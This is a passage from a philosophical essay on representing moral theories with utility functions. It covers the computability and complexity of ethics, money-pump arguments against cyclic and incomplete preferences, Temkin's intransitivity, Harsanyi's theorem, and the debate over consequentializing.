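Oesterheld says the formula is "incomputable in theory and practice". It requires enormous sums, and for P(*u*) he suggests using Ray Solomonoff's probability distribution, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions in a programming language and which no program can calculate exactly. Oesterheld does not intend the formula as a decision procedure for humans, but its uncomputability also makes it harder to evaluate. For example, it is difficult to find out whether the formula gives so much weight to trivial agents with trivial preferences that they dominate every comparison.

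Oesterheld's formula isn't yet a complete theory, which weakens the example. He leaves P(*s* | *u*) unspecified and thinks that specifying it may require solving the problem of what makes a choice rational. The infinite sum may also have no finite value, or its value may depend on the order of its terms. He suggests comparing two histories by adding up the differences between their terms, which helps in many cases but not all.

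Second, the uncomputability comes from the method of attributing preferences, which someone could change without giving up the moral idea. A program could calculate the total if the world had finitely many cells and lasted for finitely many steps, and if the formula considered only a finite list of utility functions with computable probabilities and values. A preference utilitarian could accept that version as an approximation.

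### Undecidable moral questions

An ethical system can be complete despite Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. The theorem applies to formal systems that contain enough arithmetic and have axioms that a program can list. If such a system is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements. A morality doesn't have to prove anything about arithmetic. Sandberg gave the counterexample "everything is permitted" in reply to someone who claimed that Gödel had proved there was no correct ethical system, because every framework contains situations whose moral status it cannot determine. Sandberg's example is consistent and complete, and it is also computable, with a utility function that gives every option the same number.

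Sandberg agrees that typical moral systems leave some situations undecidable. Even a theory that only counts lives can do this, depending on how we describe the choices. Suppose an agent can either save one person or switch on a machine that will release a vaccine, saving thousands, if program *n* halts. The theory requires switching on the machine if and only if program *n* halts, so no program can give the right verdict for every *n*. The no-lying theory seemed computable because the descriptions of its choices already included the number of people each act would save.

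So if uncomputable systems are unusable, any theory that requires agents to predict consequences in such cases is unusable too. A utilitarian would reply that people can estimate how likely program *n* is to halt, as they estimate the chance of rain. That is a reasonable way to use the theory, but people can also use estimates to apply other uncomputable theories.

Sandberg adds that there are less contrived cases, because finite minds often can't work out all the consequences of an act. In his view Kant's ethics is especially demanding, since it requires people to analyse what would follow if everyone adopted their policy. Rule utilitarians only need the rules that current evidence supports, and can revise them later.

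*How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (Baek, 2020) defines the good as uncomputability and deduces that no program can recognise a good action. This result depends entirely on the definition. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) argues that the halting problem fundamentally limits artificial moral agents, because a machine cannot determine in advance whether it will solve a problem or search for ever.

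It overstates the halting problem, however, by claiming that for a given machine and input, no other machine can predict whether the first will find a solution. For any one machine and input, the answer is either yes or no, so some program prints the correct answer. Turing proved that no single program gives the correct answer for every machine and input. Designers of a moral machine don't need such a program, because they can ensure that the machine always halts by having it take the most cautious option if it hasn't reached a verdict within a second. People also begin thinking about moral problems without knowing whether they will solve them. Passamonti restricts the argument to machines that develop their morality from the bottom up, and concedes in an example about a drone that some of the drone's decisions are computable.

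A time limit guarantees an answer, but it does not let anyone check all the answers in advance. Englert and colleagues consider programs that always finish in a time roughly proportional to the length of their input. They prove that no general method can tell whether some input will make such a program carry out a particular instruction. Given any program B, one can write a new program that runs B for one step per character of the input, then carries out the instruction if B has halted. The new program always finishes within the time limit, and it carries out the instruction on some input if and only if B halts.

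The instruction could be the one that outputs "torture is permitted". People might have a computable morality that judges any case in seconds and still be unable to find out whether it ever permits torture. Some programs are easier to check, and anyone who reads the rules of the no-lying theory can see that it never permits a lie. But people deciding whether to adopt a morality will often want to know what it would permit in cases they haven't thought of, and for some computable moralities they can't find out.

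### Moralities that take too long

Even if a program can compute what a moral theory recommends, a person with an hour to decide can't use it if it takes a billion years to run. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke asks how quickly the work grows as moral problems get larger. He starts with a consequentialist who can consult an oracle, an imaginary helper that instantly gives the value of any outcome. Finding the best of *n* acts takes *n* questions. Finding the best plan, which can combine several acts, takes far more, because the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its acts' values. If the order of the acts also matters, the number of plans grows even faster.

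| Available acts | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10^18 |

At a billion questions per second, the last entry would take about 210 years.

Real agents must also predict the outcomes themselves. They can do this with a Bayesian network, a common tool that shows which events affect which others and with what probability. Calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, so most computer scientists think no fast method works for every network. Approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard in general. In another of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten manager has fewer babysitters than children, and any child left alone may get into mischief. Finding the best way to assign the babysitters over time is intractable, and so is approximating it. If an agent can only partly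 observe a changing environment and plans for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. A fairly natural version of consequentialist planning is therefore uncomputable, even when none of the choices refers to a program.

Rules seem much easier to apply. Stenseke cites Lindner and colleagues, who found in 2020 that checking whether a plan is permissible under some deontological principles takes time proportional to the size of the problem. For utilitarianism, the same task is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Lindner and colleagues also found principles about avoiding harm intractable.

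But this comparison leaves out the knowledge that rules require. An agent can apply "in situation X, do Y" in a single step only if it can recognise X and Y is always the right response. For a self-driving car, "Do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom might harm people in countless ways. The Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated, has a similar problem. An agent that checks two possible acts against five of its own preferences makes 10 checks. But relying only on its own preferences can lead it astray, since a judge who wouldn't want to go to prison could never send anyone there. Checking both acts against five preferences for each of eight billion people takes 80 billion checks, which is feasible for a computer, but finding out what all those people want is much harder.

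Stenseke associates virtue ethics with learning, so applying it requires examples to learn from as well as time for each decision. Those examples may be arbitrarily unrepresentative of the situations that come later. This is a problem for any virtuous agent that has to learn from experience, even if it can act instantly once it has learned.

Limited resources can also make moral behaviour easier. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two fully rational players who know exactly how many rounds they will play will, by the standard argument, betray each other every time. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can become stable if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

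Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and suggests that consequentialism may work better as an ideal than as a way of making decisions. The supporting results, which are mostly worst-case, show that any exact method will struggle with some large problems, but they don't show that ordinary choices are among them. Someone with four possible acts can compare all 64 plans. For larger problems, an agent may have to settle for an approximation, and Stenseke notes that even an approximation with guaranteed accuracy can be far from the best option.

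### Dividing a limited budget

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality* (2026), study how an agent should spend limited resources on moral reasoning. It can consider more people and relationships, which they call breadth, or follow the consequences further into the future, which they call depth. They represent the people as points in a network and their influences on one another as connections. Breadth *b* is the number of points and connections, and depth *H* is the number of time steps the agent considers. Their simplified model of the cost is

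α*b* + β*bH*^*p* ≤ B,

where B is the budget, α and β are positive constants, and *p* is at least 1. If all three constants are 1 and the budget is 100, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look nine steps ahead. With a breadth of 20 it can look four steps ahead, and with a breadth of 50 only one. The inequality is an assumption chosen for simplicity, and the cost of comparing many possible plans could be much higher.

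Their example is an online network of two extremists, two moderates, and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Outcomes score lower when people hold more extreme views or disagree more. Sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly.

| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
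| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks only two steps ahead will sanction the connector and fail to foresee the later backlash. The difference between the scores in the last row, about 0.32, is called moral regret, the loss compared with the choice of an agent with unlimited resources. Too little breadth can cause the same loss. A moderator that treats the extremists and the connector as a single group cannot sanction some of them without the others, no matter how far ahead it looks.

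Kanwal and colleagues then interpret ethical theories as ways of allocating the budget. Utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth. Contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object to an act, consider fewer people in more depth. Deontologists save effort by excluding plans that break a rule. Virtuous people rely on dispositions they have learned, so they don't calculate consequences when they choose. Kanwal and colleagues call these interpretations "deliberately schematic" and suggest that people with the same values can disagree because they divide their resources differently.

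This may explain some moral disagreements, but it presents rules as shortcuts to a goal that many deontologists reject. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for particular values, yet their ideal agent maximises total welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less. If someone refuses to tell a lie that would save five people, the model assigns her regret even though she acted rightly under a theory that forbids lying. More time to think would not change her mind, because she isn't trying to estimate total welfare. The model could instead use a utility function for the no-lying theory, and regret would then measure departures from it. But regret is the difference between two utilities, so an ordinal function would not be enough, and someone would first have to decide how much worse a lie is than silence.

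## Whether a morality without a utility function is irrational

A theory that ranks outcomes in a circle, or leaves some of them unranked, has no utility function over those outcomes. Some defenders of utility functions reply that such a theory is defective because whoever follows it can be led into an avoidable loss. The usual argument is the money pump, a series of offers that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a version of the first published example, from 1955. A dean sells a job candidate one contract after another until the candidate is back with the first contract and $60 poorer.

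### A charity that pays to go in a circle

Suppose a charity judges programmes by how many lives they save, how fairly they spread help, and how much they respect the wishes of the people they help. The charity considers one programme better than another if the first is ahead on more of these standards than it is behind.

| Programme | Lives saved | Fairness | Respect for wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
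| A | 300 | Second | Third |
| B | 200 | Third | First |
| C | 100 | First | Second |

A is better than B because it is ahead on lives and fairness. B is better than C because it is ahead on lives and respect, and C is better than A because it is ahead on fairness and respect. A program could easily apply this rule, so the charity's morality is computable.

The charity starts with A. An official offers to let it change programmes, for a fee that would otherwise have saved one life.

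1. C is better than A, so the charity pays and switches to C, which now saves 99 people.
2. B is better than C, so it pays again and switches to B, which now saves 198.
3. A is better than B, so it pays a third time and returns to A, which now saves 297.

Three people have died for nothing, and the official can start again. The charity has lost by its own standards, because the depleted A is worse than the original on lives and equal to it on everything else.

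*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the same argument with a fee of a penny, but warns that this simple form has a serious flaw, because the charity treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose the charity knows that all three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the series. At the third offer, it would return to A, now saving 297. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to this reduced A, which is worse than C, so the charity would refuse and keep C. Accepting the first offer would then mean ending with C, which is better than A. So the charity pays once, for a programme it ranks higher, and stops. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a similar objection to the simple pump, that an agent could look at the whole series before choosing.

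Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz developed a pump that works on agents who plan ahead. The official now makes the offers below, and the series ends once the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If the charity accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps A but pays the fee | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It switches to B | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | It switches to C | It keeps A and pays nothing |

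At offer 3, the charity would take C. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. Offer 1 is then a choice between B and an A that saves 299, and it takes A. Because it planned ahead, the charity ends up with a worse version of the A it could have kept by refusing every offer. Dougherty (2013), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, also designs a pump to avoid the objection that a far-sighted agent would refuse to trade.

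Critics of earlier pumps asked why an agent should keep trusting its own judgement after making an irrational choice. This pump avoids the problem because the first rational choice ends the series.

### Sticking to a plan

Gustafsson examines several versions of the reply that the charity could decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to its decision. If the charity reaches offer 3 and still ranks C above A, keeping A goes against its ranking. If it changes its ranking so that A ranks highest, it avoids the loss by abandoning the cycle, as the argument's conclusion requires. It could also value sticking to the plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks that would be irrational, because the reasons for the plan no longer apply by offer 3.

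Many moral theories do give weight to the past, however, as when a promise made yesterday is a reason for acting today. Gustafsson discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than choose a child herself, and once it lands heads, she prefers to give the treat to Abigail, as agreed. Gustafsson accepts her preference and explains that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from one given unfairly. A kept promise can count as a different outcome too. But the charity doesn't owe it to anyone to follow its plan to refuse all offers. If having a plan were enough to make an outcome different, any series of choices could be made to look consistent.

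Another defence, from Brian Hedden, compares a person at different times to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who end up with a result that is worse for both although neither is irrational. Gustafsson answers that the players want different things, whereas the victim of a money pump wants the same things throughout. The charity does want the same things throughout, but someone who follows a rule such as "do not lie now" has a new aim at each moment, so Gustafsson's answer does not cover every moral theory.

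### Drifting between options that can't be compared

Few moral theories are openly cyclic, but many leave some options unranked. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. Suppose neither option is better according to the student's moral theory, and neither would be better even if he had slightly less money to spend on his mother's heating. The options are then unranked rather than tied, as in the choice between music and medicine. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap.

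Let A be staying at home, B joining the army, and A− staying at home after wasting some of the heating money. The student swaps A for B, which the theory permits because A is not better than B. He then swaps B for A−, which it also permits because B is not better than A−. He ends up at home with less money, although he never swapped an option for one that the theory ranks below it.

Nothing forced the student to do this. Thornley proposes a way to avoid it in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an online post about whether advanced AI systems must maximise expected utility. An agent can refuse to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, once the student has given up A, he may choose B but not A−.

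Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as the agent knows which offers are coming and its strict preferences are transitive. The policy could make the student act against her preferences only if B were worse than A−. Since A− is worse than A, both would then be worse than A, and a student who looked ahead would have kept A.

Gustafsson's book, published the year before Thornley's post, contains a money pump that is meant to force the loss. Let A−− be A− with even more money wasted, and let B− be joining the army after wasting money. No option that involves staying at home is better or worse than any option that involves joining the army. As before, accepting an offer ends the series.

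| Offer | If the student accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | He gets offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | He gets offer 3 |
| 3 | B | He gets offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | He keeps A |

At offer 4 he might choose either option, so refusing offer 3 could leave him with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get him anything better than B. He would therefore accept B at offer 3. At offer 2, A−− and B are not comparable, so he might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could then leave him with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not get him anything better than A−. He therefore accepts A−, although he could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

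This reasoning treats the student's later choices as unpredictable wherever the theory leaves him free. If he follows Thornley's policy, he knows that he won't take B− after refusing B, so he can safely refuse every offer. Gustafsson had considered a similar policy of keeping to a plan, but he thinks that nothing makes it irrational to take B− at offer 4, since B is no longer available. The student can still safely refuse B if he is the kind of person who won't take B− later and knows this about himself, even if taking it wouldn't be irrational. Gustafsson means his argument that it is irrational to take the risk to hold whatever the student expects to do, which is hard to accept if the student has good evidence that he will stick to the policy.

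The policy doesn't fill the gap either, though it might seem to show that the student prefers A to B−. He always takes A over B− if he has already refused B, but he might take either if he began with a straight choice between them. No ranking of the options alone therefore describes what he does.

Bradley reaches a similar conclusion in *Pick the sugar*, using a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that agents can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over a series of choices. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule for such agents. Among the plans that are still available and acceptable, they should choose one that was not previously worse than another. The post proves that agents who plan ahead with this rule are safe from sure loss, even under uncertainty.

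### Is completeness a demand of reason?

Thornley finds that the theorems people cite for a common claim about AI do not establish it. The claim is that an agent will pursue needlessly bad strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose.

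Gustafsson says that his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on completeness, so they fail if his argument for completeness does. His argument against strict cycles doesn't rely on completeness, so it still applies to the charity even if the case against Sartre's student fails.

Absolute rules are in a better position. They violate continuity, and Gustafsson supports that axiom only with what he calls almost a money-pump argument. He mentions a rule that satisfies the other three axioms and cannot be pumped into a sure loss. The extended no-lying theory satisfies those axioms too. Someone who follows it would save one person fewer to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of lying. Gustafsson regards similar behaviour as fanatical. But the theory values avoiding that risk more than the life, so this person gets something in return, unlike the charity, which gets nothing.

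Completeness may also seem to demand too much, since nobody has an opinion about every pair of options. Gustafsson answers that it requires only a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, much as a calculator can work out sums it hasn't stored. This shows that limited minds can satisfy completeness, but not that every comparison should produce a ranking. Someone who compares Sartre's options carefully may conclude that neither is better and that they are not equally good.

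Some economists also doubt that rationality requires completeness. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) calls completeness "highly artificial" and quotes Robert Aumann, who found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". It represents incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions instead of a single one. In the student's case, one function might put his mother first and another his country. Both would rank A above A−, but they would order A and B differently, so the theory would not rank A against B. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices that are both incomplete and cyclic, and calls a model that allows both "coherent in principle". This evidence suggests that such patterns occur outside philosophers' examples, though it cannot settle how people ought to choose.

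### Temkin's case for moral cycles

The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks some true moral rankings are not transitive. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), he argues for this using a series of pains. A torment slightly milder than two years of torture seems worse if it lasts much longer, and a still milder one seems worse again if it lasts much longer still. After many such steps, the pain is only an occasional mosquito bite over an immensely long life. If "worse than" were transitive, the bites would be worse than the torture, which almost nobody believes. He thinks this happens because different factors matter in different comparisons. When two pains are almost equally intense, duration matters most, but no duration makes a mosquito bite as bad as torture.

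One reply is to deny that every step makes things worse. Suppose the badness of a pain is its intensity multiplied by *t*/(*t* + 1), where *t* is its length in years. Each step in the table reduces the intensity by a tenth and triples the length.

| Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 66.7 |
| 90 | 6 | 77.1 |
| 81 | 18 | 76.7 |
| 72.9 | 54 | 71.6 |

The first step makes things worse, but the second makes them slightly better. The badness then keeps falling, and a pain of intensity 1 never has a badness above 1, however long it lasts. This ranking is transitive and never ranks mosquito bites as worse than torture. But it implausibly counts 18 years of pain as slightly less bad than 6 years of a pain that is only a little more intense. Other formulas move this problem to a different step, but any transitive ranking that treats the torture as worse than the bites must have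 some step where a slightly milder but much longer pain is not worse.

Whether that is worse than giving up transitivity depends on how far we can trust our judgements about the steps. These judgements become less reliable when the durations are longer than any human life, so a formula that contradicts them there may be easier to accept. John Broome objects more generally that comparatives such as "better than" and "taller than" are transitive because of what they mean. Temkin's supporters can answer that "better than" might work more like "beats" in sport, where team A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

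A money pump makes Temkin's view look worse. Someone who acts on his ranking could pay to exchange the mosquito bites for a slightly sharper but much shorter pain, pay again at each step until they reached the torture, and then pay to return to the bites. For this reason, Gustafsson treats Warren Quinn's self-torturer, whose preferences are also cyclic, as an example of irrationality.

### Whether being exploitable makes a morality false

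Temkin's supporters could accept that acting on the ranking is a bad idea and still hold that the ranking is true. Gustafsson's conclusion is about preferences, and applying it to morality requires the further premise that people ought always to prefer the better of two outcomes. If that premise is true and cyclic preferences are irrational, then a cycle in which each outcome is better than the next would require people to be irrational. Someone who thinks that value is cyclic can reject the premise or accept that morality and rationality sometimes conflict.

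Honest people lose money to liars, and nobody thinks this refutes honesty. But the honest person has kept to a rule they value, whereas the charity has let three people die without gaining anything by its own standards. The pump is therefore a good reason not to use the charity's theory for a series of decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the theory is wrong about any particular pair of programmes.

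Gustafsson also assumes that if some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. A charity that will never meet the official may reasonably ask why it should change its ranking now. Defenders can reply that the official only reveals an existing conflict. If the charity had to choose from all three programmes, it would prefer another programme to whichever one it chose, even if nobody were trying to exploit it.

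The reply that a theory without a utility function is irrational also wrongly assumes that agents are safe from exploitation if and only if they have one. An agent that goes round in a circle has a utility function over complete histories but can still lose money. The extended no-lying theory has no real-valued expected utility, yet nobody can exploit its followers for a sure loss.

### From consistent choices to utilitarianism

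Technically Exists' *On normative ethical theories*, a blog post that may be partly a joke, goes much further and claims that others can extract unlimited resources from an agent who does not behave as if it has a utility function. In the post's example, someone could trick a moral agent into giving up the equipment for life-saving surgery. The post concludes that "morality must be some form of utilitarianism".

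Even if the pumps worked against every such agent, the conclusion would not follow. An egoist who maximises expected personal income chooses consistently, so cannot be pumped this way. Neither can someone who gives every lie a fixed penalty of 995 and averages the results correctly.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed what else utilitarians need. His theorem assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the moral ranking satisfies them too, and that the moral ranking is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. The moral utility of an outcome must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

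*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ.

Getting equal, positive weights requires more assumptions, including impartiality and a common scale for different people's utilities. Utilitarianism about well-being also requires that these utilities measure well-being, an assumption Amartya Sen disputed.

The assumption about indifference excludes many moral theories without any appeal to exploitation. Suppose a lie and a true statement would leave everyone equally satisfied. Harsanyi's premise implies that neither is morally better, but the no-lying theory requires the truth. The premise can also conflict with egalitarian theories. Compare an outcome in which Ann and Ben each have a utility of 1 with a coin toss that gives one of them 2 and the other 0. The toss gives each an expected utility of 1, so both are indifferent, and the moral ranking must rank the two options equally. If the ranking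 is also impartial between Ann and Ben, giving 2 to Ann and 0 to Ben is exactly as good as giving them 1 each. An egalitarian can reject that result, and the premise behind it, without making inconsistent choices.

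## Whether a utility function explains anything about a morality

A common complaint about utility functions in ethics is that they are trivial. A function that assigns 1 to permitted acts and 0 to forbidden acts merely copies a theory's verdicts. Someone who wonders whether a white lie is wrong learns nothing from its score if calculating the score requires already knowing whether the lie is wrong.

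The complaint is fair for that function, which exists for every theory without moral dilemmas. It is less fair for functions with restricted inputs. If one ranking of outcomes gives a theory's verdicts for every agent, and the outcomes leave out the options an agent rejected, then the theory is neither agent-relative nor satisficing. If a theory's verdicts about risk fit a real-valued expected utility in which lies have a fixed penalty, then the theory cannot forbid every risk of lying. We learn something about a theory's structure when we find that it has a function of either kind, but we don't learn why its verdicts are correct.

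### Comparing the lengths of programs

Description length makes the complaint about copying more exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Let K(verdicts) be the length of the shortest program for a morality's verdicts, and K(utilities) the length of the shortest program for any utility function that represents the morality and has fractions as its values. If every choice has finitely many options and there are no dilemmas, then

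K(utilities) ≤ K(verdicts) + *c*, and

K(verdicts) ≤ K(utilities) + *d*,

where *c* and *d* are the same for every morality.

Both inequalities hold because converting verdicts to scores, or scores to verdicts, takes a fixed amount of extra code. If the first conversion takes 200 characters and the second takes 300, the two shortest programs never differ by more than 300 characters, however long the morality's description is. The same reasoning applies to the method that numbers ranked options one at a time, since its instructions for listing options and finding midpoints don't depend on the ranking.

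So a morality's description is about the same length whether it is written as rules or as a utility function, and switching from one to the other won't make a complicated morality much simpler. This comparison doesn't include running time, however. To judge one option out of a thousand, the program that uses utilities may have to calculate a thousand scores.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Fake Utility Functions* is about people who think they have found one simple utility function that captures everything worth wanting. He argues that a utility function can have any number of terms and that human values need many. A mother's love for her daughter, for example, is not derived from romantic love or any other value. He expects human values to have high Kolmogorov complexity, and thinks they can't be compressed into a simple function, just as a large computer file can't be compressed to 10 bits.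 Ten bits can distinguish at most 1,024 files.

If Yudkowsky is right, no short set of rules reproduces human morality either, because the two inequalities imply that such rules would yield a short utility function. But his evidence is that people don't derive one value from another, which doesn't prove that the shortest program for computing those values is long. The digits of pi look patternless, yet a short program can generate any number of them.

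The essay also suggests a test for which of two claims explains the other. Suppose someone says that only complexity is worth maximising, and defends this by pointing out that a mother's relationship with her child is complex, so maximising complexity would encourage mothers to love their children. That defence appeals to the value of love. Someone who valued only complexity would have to say that love matters only because it is complex, and would stop caring about it if it became simple. We can apply the same test to a utility function for the no-lying theory by asking why lies get low scores. If the only answer is that lies are wrong, the scores cannot explain why lies are wrong.

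### What makes a lie wrong

Many people who refuse to lie would say that a lie wrongs the person who hears it. On the consequentialist counterpart of their view, my lie is wrong because a world that contains it ranks below one in which I tell the truth. This second explanation may leave out the person I deceive, who is central to the first.

Alicorn, a contributor to LessWrong, makes this objection in *Deontology for Consequentialists*. The post describes how to build a "consequentialist doppelganger" of any theory by working out what the world would be like if you followed the theory, then acting to bring that world about. The doppelganger permits the same acts as the original theory, but Alicorn argues that it misses the original's point. Even if all and only animals with kidneys have spines, "has kidneys" doesn't mean "has a spine".

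The comparison understates how closely the two theories match. An animal could have kidneys without a spine, but a doppelganger matches the original in every possible world. Triangles are a closer comparison, because every possible polygon with three sides has three angles and vice versa, yet counting sides is still different from counting angles.

Alicorn says that consequentialists judge an act by what happens afterwards, while deontologists look at facts about the act itself or about what came before it, such as a promise, a right or an intention. This doesn't separate deontologists from consequentialists who count the act as part of its outcome. But Alicorn also shows that the two can predict the same harm and use it differently. If both think an act is wrong because it will hurt someone, that harm can be the consequentialist's whole explanation, but the deontologist may also need to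 know whether the agent intended the harm or should have known about it.

The dispute about the order of explanation is much older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, E. F. Carritt argued in 1928, and W. D. Ross in 1939, that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking a promise is wrong. Consequentializers answer that their opponents have the order backwards, because reasons for doing something come from reasons for preferring its outcome.

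Christopher Howard makes a more specific objection about a case where the mafia will kill five people unless you kill a sixth. He argues that the reason not to kill is the value of the potential victim, but that a consequentializer has to appeal to your self-indulgent preference not to be the one who kills. The "Kantsequentialist" answer is that this preference rests on the respect people are owed, so it isn't self-indulgent. But someone who already accepts that the victim's value makes killing wrong may not see what appealing to preferences adds to the explanation.

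People who accept the same moral rule for different reasons may have to revise it in response to different arguments. Someone who thinks lying is wrong because God forbids it has to give up the rule if they become convinced that God permits lying. Someone who thinks lying is wrong because people have a right to the truth can keep the rule, but might start to permit bluffing after hearing an argument that poker players give up that right. Before they hear any arguments, both can forbid every lie and use the same utility function, so the function doesn't show which argument would persuade which person.

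Dietrich and List define the difference between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories using their two parameters: which properties matter in each context and how they matter. A bare utility function specifies neither.

The lack of a good explanation may also be a reason to doubt the verdicts. The online post *Replacing Unfortunate Norms* warns that we might find a property that matches all our judgements about which acts are wrong but "makes little apparent sense to care about". Its author would then stop treating wrongness in that sense as important. If the only function that fits our verdicts contains a thousand unrelated exceptions, a deontologist may conclude that the function misses the reasons behind the verdicts, while a sceptic may conclude that there were no good reasons for them.

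### The charge of gimmickry

In 1974, Robert Nozick considered whether consequentialists could build side-constraints into their theory. He accepted that some changes might achieve this but dismissed them as gimmicky. Peter Vallentyne repeated the charge in the title of a 1988 paper. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a book chapter about theories that agree on every verdict, draws on the philosophy of science to examine what is wrong with a gimmick.

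André Kukla devised a way to give any scientific theory a rival that makes the same predictions. According to the rival, the theory is true whenever somebody is observing, and the universe obeys different laws when nobody is. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected that theories like this are superfluous, since they add no predictions, and parasitic, since they rely on the original theory for everything they explain.

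A consequentialist counterpart gives the same verdicts as the original theory, but the chapter argues that it isn't superfluous, because it explains them differently. The objection that the counterpart is parasitic on the original is harder to answer. Paul Hurley has called the ranking of outcomes in some of these theories an "explanatory fifth wheel", because the verdicts determine the ranking, which then yields the same verdicts. The chapter replies that this describes how philosophers found the theory, and that someone could have arrived at the same ranking independently.

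Whether that reply works depends on the ranking. People can believe they have a special responsibility for their own promises before they have any theory to copy, so Abe has an independent reason to rank his own broken promise especially low. The 1/0 function has no such support. The formula for the no-lying theory is an intermediate case. Anyone who knows whether an act is a lie and how many people it saves can calculate the act's score without consulting the theory's verdicts, but the only reason to choose that formula is that it gives those verdicts.

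### Three arguments for consequentializing

Even if consequentializing is a gimmick, it may be harmless if nobody has to believe it. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* separates three arguments for consequentializing that philosophers often treat as one.

| Argument | What it is meant to establish |
|---|---|
| Intuitive | The counterpart is more attractive than the original because it keeps what is appealing about consequentialism |
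| Assimilation | The counterpart and the original are really the same theory |
| Pragmatic | The counterpart is a useful model, whether or not it is true |

The first two arguments are incompatible, because a theory cannot be more attractive than itself. Tenenbaum (2014), in *The Perils of Earnest Consequentializing*, similarly divides consequentializers into "earnest" ones, who think the counterparts vindicate consequentialism, and "dismissive" ones, who think the counterparts show that the dispute was misconceived.

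The pragmatic argument is compatible with either of the others and is the least vulnerable to complaints about explanation. Colyvan, Cox and Steele acknowledge that their decision-theoretic models misrepresent or obscure a deontologist's justifications. Such a model can still show what a deontologist should do, even if it doesn't explain why.

The intuitive argument has to show that the counterpart gains more appeal than it loses. Andrew Schroeder takes his example of a possible loss from Frances Kamm, who bases constraints on people's inviolability, their status as beings whom others may not harm in certain ways. No act can change whether people have this status, even an act that violates someone, so a ranking that counts violations as bad doesn't capture the value Kamm has in mind. The ranking may also be hard to believe, since it may have to treat my lie today as far worse than an otherwise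 identical lie I tell next week. Schroeder doubts that we can settle by argument whether these losses outweigh the gains, because people find different things appealing.

Mark Schroeder's objection to relative goodness is also mainly a problem for the intuitive argument. If "good relative to me" is only a technical notion, the appeal of always being allowed to do what is best may not carry over to it. Supporters of the assimilation argument need only show that relative goodness can reasonably count as a kind of goodness, even if this changes the ordinary meaning of the word. Representing a morality with a utility function doesn't require even that, because the function can give Abe's broken promise a low number in Abe's ranking without anyone calling the number a measure of goodness.

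### Notational variants

James Dreier gives the best-known version of the assimilation argument in *In Defense of Consequentializing* (2011). He claims that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are notational variants, the same view in different words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to the statements that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius and at 212 degrees Fahrenheit. If Dreier is right, the explanatory objection fails because there is only one explanation, expressed in two ways.

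Dreier takes an example from John Rawls, who held that equality can help make an act right without making its outcome good. Suppose someone else says equality does make an outcome good, but gives it exactly the same role in deciding which acts are right. Dreier thinks the two would soon realise they disagree only about how to use the word "good". He extends this to other theories by arguing, following Philippa Foot, that our idea of a good outcome has too little content to differ from our idea of what to choose.

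Andrew Schroeder replies with a theory that Nozick described. Under this theory, people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice one human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and people can trade one amount of it against another, while the constraint only divides acts into those that break it and those that don't. Someone who holds this theory therefore has a reason to call happiness good and to treat the constraint as something else that matters.

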